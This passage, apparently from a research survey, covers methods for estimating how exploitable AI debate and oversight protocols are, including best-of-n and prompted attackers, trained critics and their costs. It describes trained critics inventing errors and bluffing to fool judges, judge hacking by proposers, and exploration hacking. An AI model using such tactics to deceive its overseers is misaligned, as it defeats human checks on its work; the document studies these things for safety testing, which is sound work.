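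Later methods choose games by their effect on the final ranking. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, criticize ResponseGraphUCB for resolving comparisons that may hardly affect the ranking. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the whole matrix. Before each choice, it simulates possible results for every cell and then plays the cell that should most reduce uncertainty about the ranking. In a game with only 16 cells, one choice took 80,000 calculations of the ranking. That is a lot of computation for a board game but probably little compared with hundreds of long debates, especially if the method chooses games in batches.

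This approach also lets a developer include prior knowledge, which is harder with separate confidence intervals. For checkpoints from one run, the natural assumption is that neighbours play alike, so a game in one cell also gives information about the cells around it. This assumption reduces the number of games needed when the players change slowly, but it would obscure a sudden change of strategy.

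A ranking is not quite what a safety case needs. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games that researchers can study only by simulation, describes methods that choose samples by regret, the amount a player could gain by switching to another of the listed strategies. Cross-play can measure only this part of exploitability. Other methods in the survey take increasingly large samples and stop estimating any cell that meets a pruning rule. A developer interested in the final proposer could, for example, drop a critic as soon as it is clearly weaker than the best one found so far.

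The choice of tasks matters as well as the choice of players. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) studies algorithms that pick both the agents and the task at each step, and measures how quickly their rankings approach the true one. The tests used synthetic data and programs that play Atari games. When rankings on individual tasks differed a lot from the true overall ranking, choosing tasks by proportional representation reduced the ranking error faster.

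### Estimating pairings that nobody played

Matrix completion estimates the missing cells from the ones that were played. It relies on the matrix having low rank, meaning a few numbers per player are enough to describe every result. For example, if a new critic does well against the same proposers as an older one, it will probably get similar results against proposers that only the older critic has played.

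Rowland and colleagues tried this on their soccer data and compared three ways of expressing the results. Completing the logits generally produced fewer ranking errors than completing the odds, and the raw win rates did no better. They conclude that adaptive sampling may suit developers who can afford to play every pairing at least once, and matrix completion those who can't. By this rule, adaptive sampling suits 20 checkpoints per role, since one game in each of the 400 cells costs $1 with the small players and $68 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Completion is much more attractive with 100 checkpoints per role and Kimi K3.1 Pro, where one game in each cell would cost $1,700 and 400 games in each would cost $680,000.

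*Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea and reduced the number of cells by 60% to 80% in tests on real games. Those tests had no noise, so each cell needed only one result. In an oversight game, each remaining cell still needs many games, and errors in those cells carry over to the estimates for the others.

Whether a matrix has low rank depends on the game. In a comparison that Du and colleagues cite, a purely cyclic game with 1,000 players had rank 2. The matrix for 888 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, had the full rank of 888, but the method could approximate it with a rank of 32. A rank-32 approximation is a large saving for 888 agents but doesn't help with 20 checkpoints, because a 20-by-20 matrix can't have a rank above 20. Checkpoints from a single run are probably more alike than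 AlphaStar's agents, so their matrix may well be simpler.

Which cells are played is just as important. Du and colleagues choose pairings at random, and Lee and Chen's main result assumes that every pair has a roughly equal chance of being played. They can relax that assumption if they accept a different error bound, but a band gives distant pairings no chance of being played.

A band has too few cells to determine the cycle in the sine example, even if every cell is exact. A 20-by-20 matrix of rank r has r × (40 − r) free numbers, which is 76 for the rank 2 that example needs, and the band has only 58 cells. A model with one rating per player needs only 39 numbers, because adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing. A band can therefore support this model, which rules out cycles, but not the simplest model that allows them. Combining ratings with a simple cycle generally takes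 rank 4 and 144 numbers, barely fewer than the 158 cells in the design with doubling offsets. A developer who wants to fill in a matrix this small should therefore play well over half of it or settle for a simpler model.

The estimates can be checked by hiding some of the cells that were played, completing the matrix without them and comparing the estimates with the real results. The hidden cells should include distant pairings, since a model can predict results between neighbouring checkpoints well and still miss a cycle.

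Fisch and colleagues use the same technique more safely. They complete a matrix of models and questions, then correct the predictions with real scores. For cross-play, each row would be a pairing and each column a question. The developer would run games on some questions in every pairing and predict the scores for the rest, without generating or judging those games. In large samples, the estimate is at least as precise as an ordinary average, and the best reported gain, a 30% narrower interval, is equivalent to doubling the number of games. But the correction needs some games in every pairing, so the method can't estimate the result of a pairing that was never played.

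Even a complete matrix contains only opponents that training produced. Angliss and colleagues took the highest-rated agent from each of their four Pokémon tournaments and trained a new opponent against it. After 3 million training steps, each new opponent won about 100% of its games.

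## Sampling and prompting in place of a trained attacker

A developer can find stronger opponents than the saved checkpoints without another training run by sampling many attempts at the same turn from an existing model, or by giving the model better instructions. This stand-in attacker needs little compute beyond that used to generate its text. It can prove that a pair of players is exploitable, but it is much less useful for showing that they are not.

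### Best-of-n as a policy

The simplest stand-in attacker uses best-of-n sampling. A critic writes n critiques of one solution, the judge scores the proposer's chances after each, and the critic submits the critique with the lowest score. A proposer can do the same with solutions and submit the one with the highest score.

This attacker consults the judge before it moves, which a player in the real game can't do. It still counts as a policy in the definition of exploitability, because the procedure gives every possible output a definite probability, and another player could in principle write with the same probabilities without asking the judge. Suppose a developer has a pool of N outputs, ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), and draws n of them with replacement. All n draws have rank r or lower with probability (r/N)^n. The output with rank r is therefore the best of the n draws with probability

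P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

In ten draws from a pool of 50, the best output drawn is the pool's top output 18% of the time and one of its top ten 89% of the time. The formula gives an estimate for every value of n from one pool, so the developer doesn't have to make the draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues derive the general version of this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) and use it to calculate how far best-of-n moves from the original model. They prove that the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had often given as its exact value. For a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however large n is, while the bound grows without limit. For long critiques, where no single text is likely, the bound is nearly exact.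 It is 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Because the bound grows with the logarithm of n, moving far from the original model takes a very large number of samples. The formula also limits how much best-of-n can favor any one output. For numbers a and b between 0 and 1, with a the larger, aⁿ − bⁿ is at most n(a − b), so best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely. If a critic uses some tactic in one critique out of 10,000, best-of-10 sampling raises that to at most one in 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make a rare tactic common.

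### Optimizing both players on a small tree

Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, extended best-of-n to both players in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). They wanted a way to compare debate protocols before paying for a training run. For each question, their procedure works from the end of the debate backwards:

1. Sample several solutions and several critiques of each, and have the judge score every pair.
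2. For each solution, apply the best-of-m formula to its critiques, favouring those that hurt the proposer most, and calculate the average score that remains.
3. Rank the solutions by these averages and apply the best-of-n formula to them.
4. Add up the probabilities of the correct solutions, which gives the proposer's accuracy.

The table shows an invented example with three solutions, three critiques of each, and n = m = 2. Each score is the judge's probability that the proposer should win.

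| Solution | Scores after its three critiques | Average with an ordinary critic | Average with a best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B, wrong but convincing | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| C, plainly wrong | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

With three outputs and two draws, the formula gives the best output a probability of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the worst 1/9. The best-of-2 critic therefore leaves solution B with a score of 5/9 × 0.40 + 3/9 × 0.90 + 1/9 × 0.95 = 0.63.

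B ranks first against the ordinary critic, so a best-of-2 proposer submits the correct solution, A, 33% of the time. Only one of the three critiques exposes B's mistake. The best-of-2 critic picks that critique more often, which moves A into first place and raises the proposer's accuracy to 56%.

The same tree gives a lower bound on exploitability, although Arcadia Alignment did not use its trees that way. Measuring exploitability requires changing one player at a time. When both players are ordinary, the average score is 0.58. A best-of-2 critic lowers it to 0.51 and a best-of-2 proposer raises it to 0.68, so the exploitability of the ordinary pair is at least 0.68 − 0.51 = 0.17 on these questions. If each player always chose the best output in its pool, the bound would rise to 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. The nested result can't replace the one-player scores, because it changes both players. With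 a judge that votes at random, the developer should rescore the selected outputs with fresh votes to remove the selection bias.

### The full-size experiment

Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which takes about 52,500 model calls. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both players and a discount for batch processing, this cost about $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, output one-token verdicts and added only about $3. At that rate, sampling for all 28 questions cost roughly $14,000.

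Wells and colleagues estimated the cost of a whole training run at $250, but their players were much smaller. At the prices they paid, an average call to their model, with 1,750 tokens of input and 768 of output, costs about 0.044 cents. A tree of the same shape would cost $23 per question, or about $650 for 28 questions, which is still more than twice the cost of the training run. Rebuttals account for most of that cost because they make up 95% of the calls. Without them, the tree needs 2,550 calls and costs about $1.10 per question.

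The judge was affordable only because it read each transcript once and answered with a single token. If an 8-billion-parameter judge had written eight long verdicts for each of the 50,000 final transcripts, at the 1.9 cents per game estimated earlier, judging one question would have cost $960, more than the Sonnet players. Arcadia Alignment also needed the finer scores that token probabilities provide. With five sampled votes, many solutions might tie at five out of five, and best-of-n could not rank them. In a smaller test on programming questions, the group let the judge reason and sampled it eight times per transcript. The conclusions stayed the same, though accuracy rose when the proposer played without a critic.

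The questions were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a formal proof language. Software could check every answer. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

With no critic, best-of-n proposers exploited the judge on the programming questions. By best-of-10, their win rate had risen while their accuracy had fallen. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Judge hacking can therefore appear without any training, so choosing among ten samples is a useful early test of a judge.

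Adding an ordinary prompted critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on the programming and Lean questions. A rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean. Some of these gains could have come from generating more text, so the group also gave lone proposers enough extra reasoning to match the length of the longest debates. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but not on Lean.

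Replacing an ordinary critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed accuracy in any of the three areas. Arcadia Alignment reports this as a null result, but the experiment could not settle whether optimizing the critic matters. With rebuttals, the effect on programming questions looked slightly positive, but the 95% confidence intervals included zero.

The estimates are noisy partly because best-of-n puts most of the weight on a few outputs. Fifty critiques give about as much statistical information as ten equally weighted ones at best-of-10, and about as much as five at best-of-20, so the noise grows as the attacker gets stronger. The small number of questions is a separate problem that larger trees can't fix. If the effect of a stronger critic has a standard deviation of 20 points between questions, ten questions give a margin of error of about ±12 points even when every tree is exact.

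The results for individual questions suggest why the average was so small. Selection can pick a good critique only if the model sometimes writes one. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, mainly because stronger critics could find an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the best-of-10 critic could not find such an input, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy.

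A strong critique need not be correct. In one published example, the proposer guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree-shaped network. A weak critique left the proposer with a score of 0.59, while a strong one reduced it to zero by claiming that the answer for a centre with two neighbours was 4, not the 6 given by the formula. The formula is wrong in this case, but the correct answer is 5: one move to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the second. The judge accepted the false counterexample, which counts as a win like any other when measuring exploitability.

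In a follow-up comment, a member of the team separated two effects of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality, and this had a large effect on accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critique, which is the only one of the two that is an attack, had a minimal effect except on programming questions with rebuttals. A developer who sees accuracy rise with more critiques should therefore compare best-of-m with an average over m ordinary critiques before attributing the gain to adversarial pressure.

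A convergence diagnostic can be much smaller than these trees. One solution per question and ten critiques of each solution are enough to estimate the critic's possible gain, and extra money is better spent on more questions. With Wells and colleagues' model, writing the critiques for 400 questions costs about $1.80. The developer can use a quick judge to choose one of the ten critiques, then score only that one with the careful judge used in training. The result is still a valid lower bound on the critic's possible gain in the original game, although the attack will be weaker if the two judges prefer different critiques.

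### Prompted attackers

Sampling leaves the model's instructions unchanged, while prompting gives the model new instructions, examples or feedback that shift its whole distribution of outputs. A prompted attacker can therefore make every critique use a tactic that an ordinary critic would almost never try.

The simplest substitute for a trained attacker is a prompt that tells a model to attack. Arcadia Alignment told its critics to argue that the solution was wrong, to give a concrete failing input where possible, and never to concede. One call per question is enough, but a prompt can't give a model skills it lacks. The group had turned off Sonnet's hidden reasoning to reduce cost, so the critic had to work out what was wrong with the solution in the same text that the judge would read. It often claimed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good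 reason to distrust it.

Kenton and colleagues found that a prompted attacker can be much weaker than a trained one. They told some critics to persuade the judge of the wrong verdict. At the start of training, these critics were vague and pedantic about the wording of the problem, often missed blatant errors and sometimes conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. Proposers told to give a convincing wrong answer sometimes gave this away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training against the weakened judge, the misaligned critics invented arithmetic errors and bluffed frequently, and the judge believed them. Testing only the prompted critics would have underestimated the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test.

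Training can also make a critic ignore its prompt. Kenton and colleagues' critic became equally adversarial and nitpicking whether its prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against every solution. A developer who asks a late checkpoint to try something new may therefore get its usual critique. Prompting an earlier checkpoint or a different model avoids this problem, and any resulting win still counts as evidence against convergence.

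With iterative refinement, the attacker writes a critique, sees the judge's verdict and tries again. Each attempt can build on the last, so refinement can reach critiques that independent sampling would almost never produce. However, the attacker must reread all its previous attempts in every round. Ten rounds with 768-token critiques take about 52,000 tokens of reading per question, compared with 17,500 for ten independent samples. If the judge explains each verdict in 4,000 tokens and the attacker also rereads every earlier explanation, the total rises to about 230,000. The rounds must also run one after another.

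Prompt optimization searches for a single instruction that works on many questions. A developer might generate 50 candidate prompts, test each on 100 questions and then test the best one on 400 new questions. This tests for a weakness that many questions share, which best-of-n can't do. In this respect it resembles training, which produces a single set of weights for all questions.

With in-context learning, the attacker sees a record of earlier games and their rewards, which it can use to work out what persuades the judge. Wells and colleagues tried a version of this in which the players received rewards and adapted without weight updates. The debaters openly reasoned about how to persuade the judge. Wells and colleagues felt that this was qualitatively different from what reinforcement learning would find, and decided to build a training system first. Their impression came from preliminary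 experiments, and they report no measurements to support it.

The table gives approximate costs for these attackers against fixed solutions to 400 questions. It uses the same average call as above and leaves out the solutions and the judge.

| Attacker | Critic calls | Small model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instructed critique | 400 | $0.18 | $12 |
| Best-of-10 | 4,000 | $1.80 | $120 |
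| Best-of-50 | 20,000 | $8.80 | $590 |
| Ten rounds of refinement, verdict only | 4,000 | $3.40 | $200 |
| Search over 50 prompts | 5,400 | $2.40 | $160 |

All of these take far less compute than a training run with the same model. The calls include no hidden reasoning beyond the 768 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter judge that processes 2,000 tokens per attempt and outputs a one-token verdict would roughly double the small model's figures. A long verdict for every attempt would multiply them by more than six.

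### Comparing attackers by compute

Attackers that make the same number of calls can use very different amounts of compute. The same problem arises when researchers test whether models can be made to produce harmful text. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts all the floating-point operations in an attack, including those of the attacker, the target and the judge. It then plots the share of successful attempts against the average compute used so far. It summarizes this plot, called a risk-compute curve, by the compute at which half of the attempts have succeeded.

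On one model, two attacks succeeded every time within ten steps, but one needed 6.4 times as much compute as the other to reach a 50% success rate. Success rates after ten steps would not have shown this difference. In another comparison, the version of a model with extra safety training was less resistant to a refinement attack than the original at low compute, but more resistant at high compute. If two checkpoints of a debate player behaved like this, a developer who tested both with a single small budget could misjudge which was more exploitable.

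For an oversight game, the vertical axis can show the attacker's gain in win rate, in points, and the horizontal axis can show total compute. If a model with N parameters needs about 2NT operations to process T tokens, a critic with 3 billion active parameters needs about 15 trillion operations to read and write 2,500 tokens. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 32 trillion to read a 2,000-token transcript, so it accounts for about two thirds of the arithmetic even if it writes only one token. The target uses no additional compute if the proposer has already written its solution and the protocol has no rebuttal.

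The shape of the curve matters as much as its height, because it shows whether more compute would help. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed an attack on a small model and used it on a larger one, success rose quickly but levelled off at 15%, well below 50%, so more compute would not have helped. A level curve for best-of-n critics would likewise show that further sampling gains little against that proposer, but not how much a different attacker could gain.

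### Why a failed attack shows so little

If a stand-in critic lowers the proposer's win rate by 6 points on new questions, the gap is at least 6 points, however the critic found its critiques. Failing to lower the win rate shows only that the gap is at least zero, which is true for any pair of players.

A rare strategy shows how easily a stand-in can fail. Suppose some way of writing critiques always wins, but the current critic uses it with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that it appears at least once in 50 samples is

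1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 = 0.5%

It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the strategy. That many critiques of a single solution would cost $13 with the small model and about $890 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the strategy doesn't appear in 50 samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the critic uses it less than about 6% of the time.

Sampling on many questions makes a trick more likely to turn up if it works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment's trees contained about 70,000 critiques, so a trick with that frequency would probably have appeared about seven times. It would have had almost no effect on the results, because only about one solution in 200 would have had a pool containing it. But a developer who looked at the most successful critiques from every pool might notice it, and could then put it into the prompt of a new attacker. Best-of-n can't do this on its own,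 because it starts afresh on every question. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation, since training may favour universal ways of hacking the judge that selection on single questions would miss.

Sampling is also less likely to find flaws if the model providing the samples holds back. A model that is exploration hacking during training could do the same in a best-of-n test. Buhl and colleagues suggest sampling from a trusted model, which avoids this problem, but a trusted model will often be weaker than the one under test and may miss a flaw that exists.

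### How well sampling approximates training

The best argument for stand-ins is that training also starts from what the model already does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with models that had to choose between a key, which usually worked, and a hammer, which was better once the key had failed often enough. When the base model already tried the hammer at the right moments, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between that model and the best possible policy. When the base model rarely switched to the hammer, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. Training may therefore also miss a strategy that sampling misses.

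In a related argument, Arcadia Alignment reports that best-of-10 raised proposers' win rates by more than 20 points in many settings, far more than one training step would, and sometimes produced the kind of overfitting seen in training. It also cites earlier research in which accuracy changed with win rate in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning went further along the same curve. This suggests that the direction of a best-of-n curve is a better guide to training than its end point. Arcadia Alignment adds that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players, and it had not yet compared its trees with full training runs.

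There is even an exact formula for an idealized form of training. If training maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

A developer could apply these weights to a pool of samples and calculate the trained policy without training. But a small pool can miss a strategy that the trained policy would use often. Suppose the rare strategy above earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0.5, and β = 0.05. The odds of the rare strategy grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, so the ideal policy uses it 69% of the time. Best-of-10 would use it at most 0.1% of the time, and a pool of 50 critiques will almost certainly not contain it.

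Real training falls between these extremes. A run of 51,200 debates would produce a critique that appears in 1 of every 10,000 debates about five times, even if its probability never changed, but five rewards may not be enough to make it common. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, whether the same base model could learn to switch depended on the number of attempts per question.

Training can also reach a rare strategy in stages. Suppose a winning critique combines two independent features, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so that both appear together in 1 critique out of 10,000. If the first feature helps on its own, training makes it common, and the full combination then appears in about 1 critique out of 100. If neither feature helps alone, training cannot reach the combination in this way. Wells and colleagues likewise observe that gradual weight updates can lead to behaviour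 that had almost no probability in the original model.

Their classification of experiments without training helps separate what each kind can show. Running debates and checking the judge's verdicts against the truth shows how the players behave now, which Wells and colleagues found useful for improving prompts before training. Repeated sampling, as in best-of-n, begins to approximate how the players would change, but only through behaviour the model already shows reasonably often. Targeted methods such as prompt optimization and in-context learning can go further, but they use a different learning process and may lead to different behaviour from training. Wells and colleagues expect all three to point in a similar direction at first, but are unsure how closely the last two would follow training after that.

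Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference matters over a long run. In preliminary tests, proposers trained against a frozen critic did no better than proposers with no critic, and sometimes did worse. The researchers concluded that the critic had to train as well. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed prompted critic was good enough for a best-of-10 proposer. The two results are compatible if a proposer needs more optimization pressure than best-of-10 applies to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment suggests a similar explanation for its own null result.

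The argument that training would miss the same strategies has limited value for a safety case, because it supports the local part of the equilibrium claim in Buhl and colleagues' sketch but not the global part.

### Calibrating the stand-ins with one trained attacker

A developer with enough compute to train one attacker can measure how much the stand-ins miss. The developer freezes one proposer, trains a critic against it, and then tests the trained critic and every stand-in against that proposer on the same new questions. Suppose the trained critic lowers the proposer's win rate by 15 points and the best-of-10 critic lowers it by 6. At that checkpoint, best-of-10 achieves 40% of the trained critic's gain. If the prompt search lowers the win rate by 9 points with about the same compute as best-of-10, it is the better stand-in.

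The 40% share probably falls during training, because the proposer trains against the critiques that its opponent often writes, which are also the ones that sampling finds most easily. By the end, the remaining weaknesses may be mostly ones that sampling rarely reveals. Sampling then gains less both because the proposer is stronger and because the test is less sensitive, and its results alone can't distinguish the two. Using the 40% from an early checkpoint to turn a later best-of-10 gain of 2 points into an estimate of 5 would therefore make the later checkpoint look safer than it is. For this reason, it is best to use the trained attacker on the checkpoint that the developer intends to deploy.

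One trained attacker is also only one draw from a random process. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when reward hacking will begin in a planned training run, treats the starting point as a probability distribution because repeated runs with the same settings can differ. It also finds that how often the initial model hacks doesn't determine when hacking takes over, since the learning rate, the order of the questions and the number of samples all change the outcome. Best-of-n takes none of these into account, so no formula based on samples alone can predict what a particular training run would find. *SimHack* uses reference runs that need less compute to predict runs that need more. A developer could do something similar by training several attackers for a short time, perhaps with smaller models, though whether the results carry over to debate is untested.

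The trained attacker's tactics may be more useful than its score. If it wins by inventing quotations, for example, the developer can sample 10,000 critiques from the original critic and count how many contain invented quotations. This costs about $4.40 with the small model and $300 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, plus the cost of classifying the critiques. If the tactic appears in 2% of them, a pool of 50 has a 64% chance of containing it, and best-of-50 is a reasonable test for weaknesses of that kind. If it never appears, its frequency is probably below 3 in 10,000, and the failure of best-of-50 at that checkpoint was almost no evidence about that tactic.

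The developer can then describe the tactic in a prompt and try it against every other checkpoint, using one instructed critique per question. If the prompted version wins nearly as often as the trained attacker, the developer can use it to test for the same weakness elsewhere with little compute. If it wins much less often, the trained attacker's advantage depends on skills the description leaves out, and the developer has to play the trained attacker itself against the other checkpoints.

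## Training a best response by reinforcement learning

Freezing one player leaves the other with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because an opponent that never changes is just part of the environment. Timbers and colleagues call the measurement based on this idea approximate exploitability. To estimate what the critic could gain, a developer would:

1. freeze the proposer π and measure its win rate u(π, σ) against the current critic σ;
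2. train a new critic σ̂ against π, with the judge's votes against the proposer as its reward;
3. play π against σ̂ on new questions and report u(π, σ) − u(π, σ̂).

Swapping the roles gives the proposer's possible gain. The trained critic σ̂ is only one of the critics that the exact formula covers, so the reported gain is, apart from sampling noise, a lower bound on the true gain and can be far below it.

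### How close the bound gets

In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare the exploitability their attackers found with the exact value. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, an attacker with a neural network found 86% of the exploitability of a player that moves at random and 93% of that of a trained player. In two-player Texas hold'em with restricted bets, the same method found 99% for the random player but only 69% for a player that always calls. An older method, which combines a shallow search with a poker-specific rule, found 65% for the random player and 99% for the one that always calls. The tightness of the bound therefore depends on how well the attacker's method suits the target.

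A strong player isn't necessarily good at exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. Against the trained Leduc player, a near-equilibrium program won only about 30% of what a best response could have won, because an equilibrium strategy is designed to be safe and doesn't adapt to an opponent's mistakes. Likewise, the best critic in a cross-play matrix may fail to exploit most of a proposer's weaknesses.

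The attacker's starting point mattered most in chess. Attackers that began with random weights learned to beat an AlphaZero-style program saved after 50,000 training batches, but made no progress against versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, and they don't conclude that the later versions were unexploitable.

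In Go, the attackers always found a winning strategy, but finding one took much longer when the target searched more before each move. They won by steering the game towards a final position that the target misjudged. The automatic scoring counted this position as a loss for the target, although human players would have scored it as a win. This resembles judge hacking, in that the attacker does gain under the scoring used, but the gain is weak evidence that it plays better Go.

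Timbers and colleagues suggest that the amount of training an attacker needs is a useful measure in its own right, since two players can be equally exploitable in theory while one is much harder to exploit in practice. This measure may suit debate well. If the judge makes errors that a persistent attacker will eventually find, the number of training steps needed to gain 10 points could show progress that isn't visible in the final gain.

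Random variation between training runs also affects the bound. If a training setup finds a weakness in 30% of runs, three runs with different seeds have a 66% chance of finding it at least once. If all three fail, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the setup succeeds in less than 63% of runs.

An attacker's success is easier to interpret than its failure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the highest-rated agents from several two-player training methods by training attackers against them with three seeds. The attackers eventually won more than half of their games against every method's agent, and the paper concludes that none of the agents was even close to equilibrium. In an evenly matched game, a win rate above 50% rules out an exact equilibrium, but whether the agent is close to one depends on how far above 50% the win rate is.

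### What the attackers cost

Training an attacker of the same size as the small players, for the same 100 steps, should cost no more than the estimated $250 for the original run. Two roles and three seeds require six attackers, so testing one checkpoint would cost up to $1,500, six times as much as the original training. Testing 20 checkpoints would cost up to $30,000. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about $22,000 per run, testing a single checkpoint would cost up to $132,000.

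Training one side costs somewhat less than training both. In the four-turn game, a developer trains on about 4,200 tokens per debate for a critic or 3,500 for a proposer, compared with nearly 8,000 for both. But the frozen player still has to generate its turns, so the cost per debate falls only from 0.54 cents to about 0.41 for a critic and 0.38 for a proposer. At these rates, training six attackers would cost about $1,200.

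When attacking a frozen proposer in a two-turn game, the developer can also generate the proposer's solutions once and train every critic on the same set. In the four-turn game, the proposer's rebuttal depends on the critique, so the developer still has to generate a new rebuttal for each critique.

A one-sided run may also need fewer than 100 steps. The attacker faces a fixed target, so it can train on the whole batch and probably use a higher learning rate than the one Kenton and colleagues chose to keep two-player training stable.

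These figures exclude the judge, which can easily cost more than the players. Over 51,200 games, eight long verdicts per game from the 8-billion-parameter judge would add about $970 per attacker, and one-token verdicts would add about $30. As with best-of-n, if an attack is developed with the quick judge but the final games are scored by the judge used in the original training, the result is still a valid lower bound.

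### Why attackers are cheap in Liar's Poker

In Liar's Poker, each player holds a hidden row of digits, and the players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all the hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly to play small versions of the game by self-play. They then froze copies of Solly from different points in training and trained new attackers against each copy. Each attacker was a small network, with three hidden layers of 64 units, and trained for a million steps.

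In the three-player version, one attacker played against two frozen copies of Solly. The attacker's average reward per round was about 1.0 against copies trained for only 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against much later copies. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round. Three copies of Solly playing each other average zero across the seats, so the remaining 0.25 shows that Solly had not reached equilibrium. An attacker with layers four times as large did no better, which makes it less likely that the small network limited the attacker's score, but Dewey and colleagues still describe the score as a lower bound.

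The attackers also found a weakness that elite human players could not reliably demonstrate. In the two-player version, the trained attacker won $12 per 100 hands from Solly over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of $3. The humans won $4 per 100 hands over only 100 hands, with a standard error of $10.

Solly's attackers chose from at most 28 moves at a time in the three-player game (27 possible bids and a challenge), and the program decided the winner by counting digits. A debate attacker chooses from tens of thousands of possible tokens, hundreds of times per turn. It must start as a capable language model because it needs enough mathematics to criticize a solution. Its reward comes from a judge that is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. To measure progress, Dewey and colleagues played 1,000 rounds after every 5,000 training steps, or 200,000 rounds per attacker. At a quarter of a cent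 per game, playing that many games of the four-turn debate would cost about $500, twice as much as training the attacker.

Researchers don't need to train an attacker for some larger games, because a computer can still go through every possible situation. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five board and dice games with millions of distinct situations, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. This let them compare seven training algorithms over 7,000 runs, which would be infeasible if every measurement required training a new attacker.

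Finding a best response to a language model takes no training when there are only two options to compare. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models on matching pennies, a game in which each player picks one of two options and one player wants the choices to match. It chose the opponent's better option using half of a model's replies and scored that option on the other half. Without access to a source of random numbers, the models let the opponent gain between 16% and 56% of its equilibrium payoff. With access, the gain ranged from roughly zero to 14%.

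### Ways to train with less compute

The simplest way to reduce compute is to start the attacker from the target's current opponent. It then starts with a gain of zero and already writes competent critiques, which avoids the problem that the chess attackers had. Any gain it finds is a valid lower bound. But it will mostly explore variations on the current critic's behavior, so failure to find a gain is better evidence of a local equilibrium than of a global one.

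A late critic may also be a poor starting point if its critiques have become very similar, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts. A developer with three runs could start them from the latest critic, an early checkpoint and the original model. This explores more strategies than three runs from the same starting point, but the developer can't tell how much of the variation in the results is due to chance.

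**Low-rank adapters** are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even at rank 1, the smallest possible size, because a reward carries very little information. In a run of 51,200 games with eight votes each, every reward has nine possible values, so the run provides at most about 160,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million weights.

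Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing those results, puts the compute for training an adapter at about 67% of that for full training. This matches the operation counts, because an adapter avoids calculating almost all of the gradients for the original weights, which leaves about 4 of the 6 operations per parameter. Playing the game takes another 2 operations per parameter with either method, so the total falls from 8 to about 6, a saving of a quarter. The $250 estimate already assumes adapters, so only developers who would otherwise train every weight, as Kenton and colleagues did, would save compute.

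The bound remains valid with an adapter, and evidence from mathematics suggests that it needn't be much looser. But those experiments used an answer key, and noisy verdicts may be harder to learn from. A larger adapter isn't necessarily safer. *Structure Over Scale* finds that when rewards are rare and either 0 or 1, raising the adapter's rank beyond a threshold can make a model's performance collapse permanently. A developer could mistake such a collapse for evidence that the target has no weaknesses.

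The early slope of a learning curve, which is all a short run provides, may not show where the curve is heading. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that performance typically follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then faster, and finally levelling off. Its predictions were more stable when they excluded the earliest part of training, the only part that a short run covers.

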